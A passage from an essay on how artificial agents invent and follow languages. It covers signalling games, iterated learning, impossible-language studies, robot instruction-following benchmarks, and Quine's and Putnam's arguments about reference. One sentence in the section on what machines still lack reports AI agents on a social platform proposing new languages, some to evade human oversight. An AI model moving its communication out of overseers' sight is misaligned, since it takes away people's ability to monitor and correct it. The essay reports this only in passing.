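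Transmission from one generation to the next can magnify a weak preference, so a feature found in every language doesn't have to come from a strong innate rule. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes how Fausto Carcassi, Shane Steinert-Threlkeld and Jakub Szymanik passed random quantity words through 300 generations of ten simple neural networks each. The networks had a mild tendency to learn words like "more than three" more easily. Such words stay true if more of the same things are added, unlike "an even number of". Over the generations, the languages came to consist largely of words with this property.

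Researchers still dispute whether people bring rules specific to language or only general traits, such as limited memory and a preference for regularity. Results from the chains can't distinguish between these explanations, because both would produce the same drift toward structure.

### A game for inventing a code

Most experiments on machines use the *Lewis signalling game*, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender f sees a thing s and produces a message f(s), and a receiver g has to act on that message alone. The players start without agreed meanings, and both gain if the receiver identifies s correctly, which means g(f(s)) = s. In a common variant, the receiver picks the thing out of several candidates. When artificial agents develop a signalling system because of such rewards, researchers call it *emergent communication*.

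Success doesn't show that the code has a grammar. The usual test is *topographic similarity*, the correlation between the distances among meanings and the distances among their messages. For example, two codes might each name four objects with two-symbol messages. In code 1, the red mug is AX, the red bowl AY, the blue mug BX and the blue bowl BY. In code 2, the same objects, in the same order, are AX, BY, BX and AY. The table shows how many attributes and how many message symbols differ between each pair of objects.

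| Pair of objects | Attributes that differ | Symbols that differ in code 1 | Symbols that differ in code 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug, red bowl | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red mug, blue mug | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red mug, blue bowl | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red bowl, blue mug | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red bowl, blue bowl | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue mug, blue bowl | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In code 1, the columns match and the correlation is 1. Code 2 has a correlation of −0.5, although it distinguishes all four objects equally well. Its second symbol always gives the kind of object, but A means "red" before X and "blue" before Y.

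Four objects are too few for a serious test. Of the 24 ways to give them four different messages, 8 score 1 and 16 score −0.5, so one code in three looks perfectly compositional by luck. The measure also misses some kinds of order, such as the awkward rule that Code 2 follows. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (Gilberti, Storks and Dai, 2025) gives human examples: "sang" marks the past by changing a vowel inside the word, and the Spanish ending "-amos" expresses person, number and tense in one piece. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a code is an arbitrary list.

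### From Steels's cameras to neural networks

Luc Steels, a Belgian computer scientist, had robots play such games in the 1990s. In his best-known experiment, Talking Heads, the robots were swivelling cameras facing a whiteboard of coloured shapes. A speaker chose a shape, looked for a feature that set it apart from the others, such as its colour or position, and produced a word for that feature. If it had no word, it made one up. The listener guessed which shape the speaker meant, and after a wrong guess the speaker indicated the right one. Both then adjusted the scores of their words, so successful words gradually replaced their competitors. Over thousands of games, the population came to share a vocabulary.

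The robots invented their own words and formed their own categories from camera readings. Steels supplied the rules of the game, the means of pointing, and the procedures for dividing up sensor readings, inventing words and keeping score. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, list later simulations by Steels and others in which agents developed word order, case marking and grammatical agreement. Programmers gave those agents procedures for building grammatical rules, while a homesigner has to find such procedures without that help.

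From about 2017, researchers replaced these procedures with neural networks. A typical sender and receiver start with random weights, and training makes messages more probable if they led to a correct choice. The codes work, but *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) describes them as often not compositional. Satwik Kottur and colleagues found in 2017 that two agents discussing an object's attributes developed a compositional code only after the experimenters restricted the agents' vocabulary and removed one agent's memory.

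*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) summarises a 2020 study by Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues, which found that more compositional codes did not generalise better to new objects but were easier for new listeners to learn. Two networks that only talk to each other never meet a new listener, which helps to explain why they gain little from compositional codes.

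The obvious remedy was to add generations. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) describes the usual method, which alternates two phases. In the interaction phase an agent learns to do the task, and in the imitation phase a network with fresh random weights learns the code from its predecessor. Early results were mixed. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) reports that topographic similarity kept rising over the generations for two ways of presenting the objects to the network but not for a third. It gives only one run for each. *Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) found a modest gain, well short of the clear structure that iterated learning had produced in earlier programs designed to learn grammatical rules.

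### Generations, populations and small alphabets

Newer experiments with neural agents produce more structure under some conditions. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) used messages with two positions and five possible symbols in each. With iterated learning, 43 of 80 runs (54%) passed the paper's threshold for a compositional code, compared with 20% without it. Agents without iterated learning scored 93.6% on training examples but 77.7% on new ones. An alternative method, which rewarded the speaker for economy and the listener for quick understanding, never produced a compositional code. Every run with four agents instead of two produced a compositional code.

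These agents received image descriptions from a vision network that other researchers had already trained, so they didn't have to learn to see. The experimenters kept that network fixed. When they instead let it change during training, the agents did better on training examples but worse on new ones. The experimenters also supplied the two-slot message format and the schedule of generations.

Devon Jarvis and colleagues studied iterated learning in networks simple enough to analyze mathematically. According to Neuroscience News, the data became more structured over the generations because structure makes learning easier. The starting data already had properties similar to those of human language, so the study shows how existing structure can grow, not how it begins.

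Toquebiau and colleagues focused on interaction. Their networks take turns as speaker and listener with changing partners, and a listener also learns to imitate the speaker. After two million rounds about colours, ten agents succeeded 99% of the time, and two agents that saw the same scene used the same symbol 93% of the time. When half the agents only spoke and half only listened, they still succeeded 97% of the time, but agreement between speakers fell to 6% because the listeners had learned each speaker's separate code. New agents learned the more widely shared languages in about half as many rounds as the least shared ones.

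In experiments with photographs of faces, the agents formed categories that no person had given them. One symbol was associated with smiling, youth and blond hair. This comes closer to improvisation than most neural experiments do, but each message is a single symbol from a fixed set of 100, so the agents can't combine symbols grammatically. The experimenters also built the imitation rule into the training.

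Human languages build words from a small set of sounds that mean nothing by themselves. Gilberti and colleagues imposed a similar limit by giving agents eight characters and messages nine characters long, then asked them to communicate a verb-like root and properties such as tense and person. The agents merged grammatical properties into one piece, as in Spanish "-amos", more often than they merged a property with the root. Adding a constraint that imitates ease of pronunciation made them more likely to string pieces together, but their codes were still less compositional than the Spanish and Arabic verbs used for comparison. The agents received root, tense and person as separate inputs, whereas the children in Managua had to find such divisions in what they saw.

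### Language models as players

A language model has already learned human languages before the game begins, so its training included many examples of compositionality, and researchers can give it the rules in English.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave copies of Llama 3 70B random names for groups of one, two or three coloured shapes. Pairs of copies then played four rounds of a signalling game, and every exchange updated the vocabulary in their prompts. In 15 simulations the languages became more structured, and the more structured ones extended better to unseen groups. In the most structured language, "ginu" referred to a particular shape and "pepi" to a group of two, so "ginupepi" meant two of that shape. The same word covered orange, blue and green versions of the shape, because the language barely marked colour.

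Kouwenhoven and colleagues then passed languages along six chains of eight generations. The models reproduced the languages much more accurately after a single generation, as people had done in the laboratory. But the signals grew longer, and the share of distinct signals fell from 71% to 52%, so more things shared a name. The researchers suspect that long signals survive because everything fits easily into the model's prompt, whereas people have to remember it. They also passed on only the more structured of the two agents' vocabularies, which makes the chains weaker evidence that transmission alone would favour structure in language models.

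Memory works differently in an experiment by Talebirad and colleagues, which has no generations. Two copies of GPT-5.4 mini played 200 rounds of a game about eight objects that differed in colour, shape and size. All agents saw the last 20 rounds, and some could also keep a private notebook. With 25 possible messages, agents with notebooks were right 87% of the time over the last 50 rounds, compared with 75% for those without and 25% by chance. Most codes were still lookup tables. In one of the clearer exceptions, the sender used its notebook to assign letters to "red", "blue", "circle" and so on, and added the rule "Use color+shape as primary code; size only if needed."

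The notebook improved coordination but did not reliably produce a grammar. At this message size, topographic similarity averaged lower with notebooks (0.10) than without (0.38), although both figures varied widely over just three runs. The prompt already described the objects in English by colour, shape and size, and included an instruction to develop consistent conventions. So the sender in the exceptional run got the parts of its code from the prompt, and its own contribution was to assign each part a symbol.

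Anand and colleagues report the most impressive code. The sender was GLM-5 and the receiver was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, models from different companies. The 4,096 objects were strings of four letters drawn from eight, and each message was a string of twelve symbols of two kinds. The models' weights stayed fixed. Each player had a separate optimizer, which used Claude Opus 4.8 to read that player's past rounds and rewrite its instructions. Neither optimizer had access to the other player's side.

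The pair chose correctly from eight candidates 90.6% of the time on objects they had never encountered. Chance is 12.5%, and a receiver that only exploits repeated letters would reach 58.9%. The code gave each letter its own block of three symbols. Its topographic similarity was 0.47. A perfect code of this kind scores only 0.50 in this game, because changing one letter can change one, two or three symbols. The code still worked after the experimenters removed all record of past rounds, because both players' instructions now contained it.

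The players didn't have to work out the parts of an object, because each object was given as four separate letters and the message had exactly enough room for four equal blocks. Both sets of instructions numbered the eight letters in binary, a system that people invented and the models had learned from text. That probably explains how two optimizers arrived at the same code independently.

A harder game allowed no separate blocks. Its 216 three-letter objects had to fit into messages of eight symbols, so the natural solution was to treat each object as a number in base six. With the original method, the receiver was right only 11% of the time, against 5% by chance. When the experimenters told it the sender's rule, it was right 97% of the time, so it could follow the rule but saw too few successful rounds to discover it. The pair succeeded in some runs after the experimenters penalised the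 sender for using one message for two objects, kept successful rounds in the receiver's memory for longer, and let the sender settle on a code first. The children in Managua had no one to diagnose their misunderstandings and make such adjustments.

### What machines still lack

Some pairs of small neural networks arrive at a compositional code without copying one from a partner, and GLM-5 and DeepSeek did so with help from a third model. It is therefore no longer true that a machine "lacks a human-like process of inventing grammar", if that means it can't arrive at such a code without copying.

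The claim is true of the languages that today's models use. They learned English and Chinese from text and had no part in shaping the grammar. The same is true of any individual speaker of English, but a child who learns English today has the same kind of memory, senses and needs as the many generations of children it passed through. A language model is a different kind of learner, and when languages pass through models instead, they can drift in other directions, as happened in Llama's chains, where the signals became long and ambiguous.

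"Process" can also mean the whole course of events in Managua. The pupils had something they wanted to say, divided up their own experience to say it, and kept what their friends understood. Younger children then rebuilt the language from what they saw. No machine experiment described here reproduces all of this without outside help. Researchers choose the task and reward success. They usually decide what the parts of a meaning are, and in experiments with generations, they decide when a new one begins. Toquebiau's agents come closest to the children in finding their own categories, and the agents of Anand and colleagues come closest in combining parts, but neither set of agents does both.

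Language models may be starting to improvise languages outside such games. Anand and colleagues mention observations of AI agents on a social platform that proposed new languages to each other, some to save words and some to evade human oversight. But proposing a language is only the first step, and homesigners get that far alone. The later steps need a community that uses the language and newcomers who learn it from incomplete examples.

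For a VLA, the claim holds in every sense. Its outputs are movements, so it can't propose a word, and in normal use its weights don't change when a person misunderstands it or rephrases a request. But a general language model running a robot could take part in a signalling game, and might even develop a code with the person giving it instructions. A robot may not need any of these abilities to obey an English sentence, because following a grammar requires less than inventing one.

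## Following instructions in a language the machine could not have invented

Someone who has learned "push the red cone" and "watch the blue pole" can easily understand "push the blue pole", even though the two examples don't settle what it means. Suppose a robot may receive 180 different commands and its makers teach it 60 of them. Based on the lessons alone, each of the other 120 could stand for any of the 180 goals. That makes 180¹²⁰ ways to interpret the whole set, a number with 271 digits, and all of them fit the lessons equally well. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever leads it to pick one of these interpretations.

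An argument from such biases gives a reason to doubt that a machine will extend its commands as people would:

1. Over many generations, human languages have come to suit the biases of human learners.
2. A listener who shares those biases extends words and constructions to new cases as the speaker does.
3. A machine trained on text or on recorded robot movements need not share them.
4. It can therefore agree with people on every sentence in its training and still diverge from them on new ones.

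The conclusion is only that a machine *can* diverge. It still holds if a robot extends its commands correctly, and one robot's failure doesn't show that such failures are common.

### Whether people share the biases

The laboratory chains, in which languages became easier to learn as people passed them on, support premise 1, and so does word order. Languages that put the verb before its object, like English, mostly have prepositions ("in the house"), while languages that put the verb last tend to place such words after the noun. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people learned miniature languages. English-speaking adults and children favoured these consistent orders, and so did native speakers of the rare languages that lack them, whose preference is hard to explain by habit.

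However, some common features of languages come from the needs of communication or from historical accident rather than from learners, as Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) point out in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*. Premise 1 is therefore true of only some features of English.

*Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (2019) tested something close to premise 2. People learned made-up words that stood for symbols, then responded to unfamiliar instructions. In three trials, 93.9% of responses gave the symbols in the same order as the words, although nobody had shown the participants how to combine words. Participants also tended to assume that a new word doesn't stand for something that already has a name, and that each word stands for exactly one symbol. When the experimenters made these two assumptions conflict, the responses split evenly, so two people with the same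 biases can still extend a word differently.

### Impossible languages

Linguists call a language *impossible* if it breaks constraints that they believe all human languages obey. One example is a version of English with a marker exactly four words after each verb, since no known language has grammatical rules that count that many words. Noam Chomsky and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models learn such languages as easily as real ones and so can't explain how people learn language. The practical concern for anyone who instructs machines is that a learner with no preference against counting might infer a counting rule from ordinary examples that happen to fit one.

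Most experiments on this question compare *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain a model is about text it has not seen before:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ | earlier words))

Here N is the number of words or word pieces in the text, and p is the probability the model gave each one. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely words.

In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on English and on scrambled versions of it. All the scrambled versions were harder to learn. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, extended the test to 12 languages and mostly confirmed the result, but English with its words rearranged in groups of three was easier for the model than real Russian, Turkish or Arabic. Ziv and colleagues then compared nine languages with their impossible variants and found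 the real language easier in 28 of 54 cases, about what chance would give. Ziv's team divided text into tokens differently and used other training settings. If such choices can remove the advantage of real languages, that advantage can't be very strong.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the variants the models do struggle to learn are simply random or more complex. One of them uses a different word order for each sentence length, which would make it harder for any learner, whether or not the learner's biases resemble those of people.

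Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who worked on the 2024 study, reply that a bias can make some languages easier to learn without ruling others out. People may not be so different. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. On the opposing side, *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) cites brain scans showing that impossible rules suppress activity in a network that includes Broca's area, a region involved in language, so people may learn such rules by treating them as puzzles.

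People and models do seem to share a preference for languages in which nearby words help to predict each other. In people it probably comes from fading memory, but a model like GPT-2 has every earlier word available at once, so its preference is more surprising. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, constructed languages of six symbols in which the last k symbols carry no information about the next one, with k from 1 to 8. GPT-2 took longer to learn them as k increased, but in every case it came within 1% of the best possible score. Similarly, when Xu and colleagues reversed one word-order pattern at a time in English and Japanese text, their models often learned the altered languages more slowly but ended up about as good on some measures.

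The difference is smaller still in larger models. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much scrambling raises perplexity. The reordering by sentence length raised it by 58% for GPT-2, 37% for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights and 17% for Qwen2.5 with 14 billion. The marker four words after the verb raised it by 33%, 13% and 1%. But the larger models had already learned ordinary language from huge amounts of text. They may have learned to decode scrambled English instead of acquiring a new language, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that earlier training from the effect of size.

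These results favour premise 3. The biases that models share with people are weak and mainly affect how fast they learn. But ease of learning is only indirect evidence about premise 4, which concerns how a model handles cases its training did not settle. Yang and colleagues came closer to testing this by using noun phrases in word orders that no known language uses. Perplexity did not distinguish these orders from real ones, but GPT-2 generalised better from the real ones.

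In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) had fifteen pairs of people, and another fifteen people each paired with Llama 3 70B, play the signalling game that copies of the model had played in the earlier simulations. All three kinds of pair came to communicate reliably, but the languages that developed between copies of the model were less varied, and they more often used one name for several things. The languages of the mixed pairs were closer to those of the human pairs. Different biases evidently do less harm when the partners can adjust to each other, which a VLA with fixed weights can't do.

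### Why a machine might follow us anyway

If human biases shaped English, English text contains the regularities they produced. A model that predicts the text well has to learn those regularities, whatever biases it started with. This is a strong objection to premise 4 when the new sentence resembles some of the billions in the training text. It is weaker for robots, because text mainly connects words with other words. The connection between words and movement has to come from recordings of robots, which are far scarcer.

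Language models also handle grammar well without having invented it. Futrell and Mahowald discuss the example of turning "the dog is barking" into a question. A learner could move either the first "is" or the main clause's "is" to the front. Both rules work here, but only the main-clause rule gives the right question for "the dog that is barking is hungry". In 2018, Tom McCoy and colleagues found that networks trained on ambiguous examples learned a rule based on word positions. In 2025, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the rule based on sentence structure. Changing the objective was enough for the models to learn the rule people use, without any built-in human biases.

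Others would accept all the premises but deny that they matter, because if a robot does what its users mean, they have no reason to care whether it shares their biases. That is reasonable, but someone still has to find out whether the robot does what users mean when they give it a new command.

### The Okinawa robots

Researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) build small networks that learn words together with movements. *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a robot arm and blocks in five colours. Eight verb phrases, such as "grasp" and "move left", were combined with the colours to make 40 commands. The network learned from camera images, the arm's joint angles and the commands. In the test, it had to predict the images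 and joint angles for commands it had not been taught, so the arm did not move.

The researchers repeated the experiment with smaller vocabularies, down to three colours and three verbs. When they taught the model about 80% of the combinations, it succeeded on 57% of the rest with the smallest vocabulary and 71% with the largest. With larger vocabularies, the model still managed when trained on only 60% of the combinations, but at 40% it did badly with every vocabulary. Most failures were competent movements with the wrong colour or action. In OIST's *New, embodied AI reveals how robots and toddlers learn to understand*, Vijayaraghavan says the model learned a word better the more contexts it appeared in.

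A later study replaced the recordings with trial and error. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, simulated a vehicle with an arm, touch sensors and a camera of only 16 by 16 pixels. Six verbs, six colours and five shapes made 180 commands, such as "watch magenta pillar", and the researchers taught 60 of them. Whenever the robot achieved any of the possible goals, even the wrong one, a second input named what it had just done. The network learned to choose movements that maximise

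r + D(q ‖ p) + H

where r is the reward for carrying out the command and H measures how varied the movements are. The middle term is what the researchers call curiosity. It compares the network's estimate of its situation before the latest sensor readings (p) with its estimate afterwards (q), and it is large when the readings were informative.

After 60,000 rounds of training, the robots carried out 85.1% of the untaught commands. Without the curiosity term they carried out 41%, but this rose to 80.8% with twice as much training, so curiosity mainly sped up learning. Reducing the vocabulary had a larger effect. With only 48 possible commands, a third of them taught as before, the robots carried out 25% to 29% of the rest. The larger vocabulary also came with more training sentences, 60 instead of 16, and each colour appeared in about ten of them instead of four, so the experiment doesn't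 show which of these differences helped.

The researchers also swapped the meanings of "watch magenta pillar" and "be near green pole". In nine of ten robots, success on these commands first rose, then fell as the network began to apply its general pattern to them, and finally recovered. The network did this although no one had programmed a rule of grammar into it. Children go through a similar phase when they extend a regular pattern and start to say "goed" after having said "went". Final success on the swapped commands ranged from 5% to 90%. Jun Tani, who leads the research group, warns in OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* that the robots don't think like children.

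None of these robots could have invented its commands, yet the curious robots carried out most of the new commands correctly. Evidently, a learner can extend a language it couldn't have invented. But the evidence covers a very small part of grammar. Every command had a verb, a colour and a shape in the same order, and the robots never had to distinguish "the mug on the shelf" from "the shelf on the mug".

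### Large robot policies and new combinations

Most VLAs are far larger and start from networks already trained on human language. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested nine policies, seven VLAs and two world-action models. In many robot tests, the starting scene suggests only one sensible task, so a policy can succeed without using the instruction. RoboFollow uses each of four starting scenes for 16 different tasks, a fifth for seven and a sixth for four. On average, a scene leaves the task as uncertain as a choice among about 14 equally likely ones, compared with about two in LIBERO, a widely used set of tests.

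The researchers trained each policy further on 3,750 simulated episodes and tested it at four levels. They scored *intent* (whether the robot went for the right object, place or route) separately from *execution* (whether it completed the step). The table gives intent scores, in per cent, for two models from the company Physical Intelligence (π0.5 and π0) and one from NVIDIA. Each score is an average over four groups of tasks, covering spatial relations, object properties, the path of a movement, and simple logic such as "not" and "if".

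| Level | What differs from training | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | 92.1 | 93.6 | 64.1 |
| L1 | The objects swap places | 56.0 | 43.5 | 22.4 |
| L2 | The instruction combines known words in a new way | 38.5 | 26.7 | 22.3 |
| L3 | Both | 36.1 | 29.8 | 22.0 |

The policies had practised these movements, and π0.5's execution score stayed within about three points of its intent score at every level, so poor handling doesn't explain the decline. Scores fell most sharply on instructions about spatial relations. π0 scored 98.2% in the familiar layout and 0.0% after the objects swapped places, which suggests that it had learned to associate each sentence with a location.

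A better understanding of the scene did not solve the problem. On 20 questions about the objects, their colours and positions, the language component of π0.5 answered two correctly, while the newer vision-language model Qwen3-VL answered 19. Yet a policy built on Qwen3-VL had an intent score of 68% in familiar scenes and 6% after the objects were moved. Doubling the number of recordings raised π0.5's scores but left the gap between L0 and L2 at about 55 points. Using five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised the L3 score from 41.5% to 53.0% but hardly changed the L2 score.

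A small trial on a real robot gave a similar result, with 20 successes in 40 attempts on training instructions and 6 in 40 on new ones, though the two sets of tasks weren't closely matched. Guo and colleagues did not test training on more varied layouts. They mention that the newer π0.7, trained on more diverse data, reportedly follows instructions better. They also did not test Gemini Robotics 2.5, so the scores don't show what the best current robots can do.

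### When "red" means "down"

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an especially clear divergence. A robot had to pick up either a red object or a blue one, placed one above the other. Some instructions named a position ("top" or "bottom") and others a colour. In training, the red object was always at the bottom when the instruction named a colour. For the test, the researchers put it at the top. The robot had practised reaching for both positions, so this required no new movement.

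| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

A policy that ignored the instruction and always reached for the upper object would score 100% for "red" and 0% for "blue". GR00T scored 5% on both, so the words affected what it did. It had learned to move down when told "red", regardless of which object was there, and this would have looked perfect in the training layout. Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction, and π0.5 often stopped before reaching either object.

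GR00T best illustrates premise 4, because its interpretation matched the human one on every training example. A person who had only ever moved down on hearing "red" might make the same mistake, but people have heard the word in thousands of other situations. The difference may therefore come less from innate biases than from experience, which the argument leaves out. More varied recordings could supply that experience, as they could for the robot that always reached left.

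### Three failures that look alike

A robot that leaves the red mug on the table may have failed in any of three ways. It may have failed to *parse* the instruction, or work out how the words fit together. It may have parsed the sentence but *bound* a word to the wrong thing, as GR00T did with "red". Or it may have got the meaning right and lacked the motor skill, like the simulated robot that found the cooking pot but couldn't lift it.

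| Failure | A test that isolates it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Keep the words and objects but change the structure, for instance from "put the mug on the bowl" to "put the bowl on the mug" | Training on sentences that differ only in structure |
| Binding | Keep the sentence and move the objects | Recordings in which the word's meaning no longer coincides with a position or movement |
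| Motor skill | Check whether the hand goes to the right object, and ask for the same movement with a familiar command | More practice, or a better hand or controller |

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* also describes an experiment in which robots learned to pack a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. They succeeded in 40% to 75% of attempts. When the instruction was to pack fries and then a drink, success fell to between 0% and 15%, and the robots typically reached for the burger. They already had the motor skills, but they may have misprocessed the order of the steps, connected "fries" with the wrong thing, or formed a habit of starting with the burger whatever the instruction. An engineer could begin to separate these explanations by giving the command "pack the fries" while the burger is still on the table. If the robot packs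 the fries, it has connected the word with the right movement, and the problem is in combining the two steps.

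## Which internal state a word picks out

GR00T responded to "red" as if it meant "down", which fit every training example and failed only when researchers moved the objects. The philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that some rival meanings of a word would fit every possible example. If so, no test could show what "mug" refers to, or which of the roughly 16 million numbers in a VLA's internal state stand for it.

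### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator writes down "rabbit". She has worked out the words for yes and no, so she can test her guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker says yes to a rabbit of another colour and no to an owl.

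A second translator guesses that "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part", such as an ear that is still on the rabbit. He asks the same questions as the first and gets the same answers, because wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts. Quine thought there is no fact about which translation is right, so more evidence would not settle the question.

In practice, translators still choose "rabbit", although Quine saw no objective basis for the choice. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes the maxim he thought guides them, that a short expression probably refers to something that lasts, is fairly uniform and moves as a whole against a contrasting background.

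An engineer who looks inside a VLA faces much the same problem as the translator. If a pattern in the internal states appears whenever a mug is in view, it also appears whenever an undetached mug part is in view. The ambiguity doesn't matter for some jobs, such as lifting a mug, which lifts all its parts, but it matters for others, such as washing, because a robot that took "mug" to mean the handle would wash only the handle.

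### Swapping the mug and the bowl

Putnam's argument produces rival meanings that would make no difference even to how the robot does the washing. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* describes the simplest version, which changes which objects words refer to, so that "cat", for example, applies to cherries.

In the example of the table with the mug and the bowl, let π be a swap that sends the mug and the bowl to each other and leaves the table and the shelf alone. Every name now refers to the object that π assigns to its old referent, so "the mug" refers to the bowl. Every predicate changes to match. "Red" used to apply to the mug, so it now applies to the bowl. The mug is on the table, so "on" used to hold between the mug and the table, and it now holds between the bowl and the table.

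| Sentence | Ordinary meaning | Swapped meaning | Truth value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The mug is red" | The mug is among the red things, {mug} | The bowl is among the things "red" now covers, {bowl} | True in both |
| "The bowl is red" | The bowl is in {mug} | The mug is in {bowl} | False in both |
| "The mug is on the shelf" | The pair (mug, shelf) is in the relation "on" | The pair (bowl, shelf) is in the new relation, which requires the mug to be on the shelf | False in both until the robot moves the mug, then true in both |

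In general, an object a belongs to a set R exactly when π(a) belongs to π(R). Words like "not" and "and" only combine truth values, so they can't introduce a difference. Neither can "every" and "some", because the swap leaves no object out.

The swap also doesn't change how the robot carries out instructions. To obey "put the mug on the shelf" under the swapped definitions, the robot has to bring the bowl into the new "on" relation with the shelf. The bowl is in that relation exactly when the mug is on the shelf in the ordinary sense, so the robot picks up the mug. Since the definitions adjust to every possible arrangement of the objects, no test of the robot's behaviour could reveal the swap.

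GR00T's mistake was different because it affected one word while the others kept their usual connections. An engineer could make a similar mistake by labelling one internal state according to the swapped scheme and the rest according to the ordinary one, and "the mug is red" would then be false. The same freedom in assigning words to states exists in programs that turn internal states into sentences, so a perfect reconstruction of the state doesn't determine what the words mean.

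A swap similar to Putnam's is possible inside a network. If an engineer exchanges two neurons in a layer, along with all the weights that lead into and out of them, every output stays the same. Two robots that behave identically can therefore store information about the mug in different places. A word can only correspond to a pattern that has a certain relation to the other patterns in the same network, not to a fixed position in the list of numbers.

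Putnam didn't believe that reference is this loose. He used the argument against metaphysical realism, the view that even a theory that fits all possible observations might be false.

### Causes, simplicity and naturalness

One reply is that "mug" refers to mugs because mugs *cause* people to use the word. Putnam answered that "cause" is also a word, so the swap can reinterpret it too. David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, objected that causation itself has to connect the word to mugs, whatever anyone's theory of causation says.

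If Lewis is right, causal contact rules out the swapped meanings, but it doesn't settle which of the things that affect the robot an internal state is about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, recall Jerry Fodor's point that a causal chain has many links. The mug reflects light, the light makes a pattern on the camera sensor, and the pattern changes the internal state. That state could be about the mug, the light or the pattern. Millière and Buckner note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that Putnam himself thought speakers must also intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as other people do.

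Another reply is to prefer the simplest interpretation, which again excludes the swap. But what counts as simple depends on the concepts one starts with. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, illustrate this with "grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In their version, something is grue if it is green and observed before 2050, or if it is blue and not observed before then. This definition mentions a date, but someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". A robot starts from pixels and joint angles, and in those terms "move down" may well be simpler than "move to the red object", so a preference for simplicity could favour GR00T's mistake.

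Lewis proposed that some ways of grouping things are objectively more natural than others, and that words refer to the most natural candidates that fit their use. This excludes "grue" whatever concepts one starts with. The proposal works best for kinds like gold or water. Mugs differ from cups and beakers mainly in how people make and use them, so naturalness does little to determine which things count as mugs. The proposal also doesn't give an engineer a way to find the internal state that corresponds to a word.

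### When translation is guaranteed

Philosophers call the set of concepts a mind uses to divide up the world its *ontology*. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's ontology contains a given concept. They point out that babies learn words from only a few examples, so they must do most of the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word.

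In their setting, two agents observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, which might be two views of the same table. Each agent has a model with a *latent*, written Λ, which is a hidden variable that explains what it observes. The agents may use very different latents, but they must predict the same observations:

P(X₁, X₂ | person's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | robot's model)

Two conditions then matter. *Mediation* means that the latent accounts for everything the two observations have in common. Once an agent knows Λ, seeing X₁ gives it no further information about X₂:

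P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

*Redundancy* means that either observation alone is enough to work out the latent, up to a small error ε:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

H is the remaining uncertainty, measured in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*.

The main theorem is that any mediating latent determines any redundant latent. A redundant latent can be worked out from either observation, X₁ or X₂, so it consists entirely of information they share. A mediating latent contains all the information they share, so it must contain the redundant latent.

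If a person's concept is a natural latent, it is therefore a function of any latent the robot uses that mediates between X₁ and X₂. No weaker condition would guarantee this. The robot could use X₁ as its latent, since X₁ accounts for whatever it shares with X₂, or it could use X₂. The person's concept is a function of the robot's latent in both cases only if each observation alone determines it.

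Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Suppose the robot's latent is the bias, while the person's is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch.

- Mediation holds exactly, because anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first.
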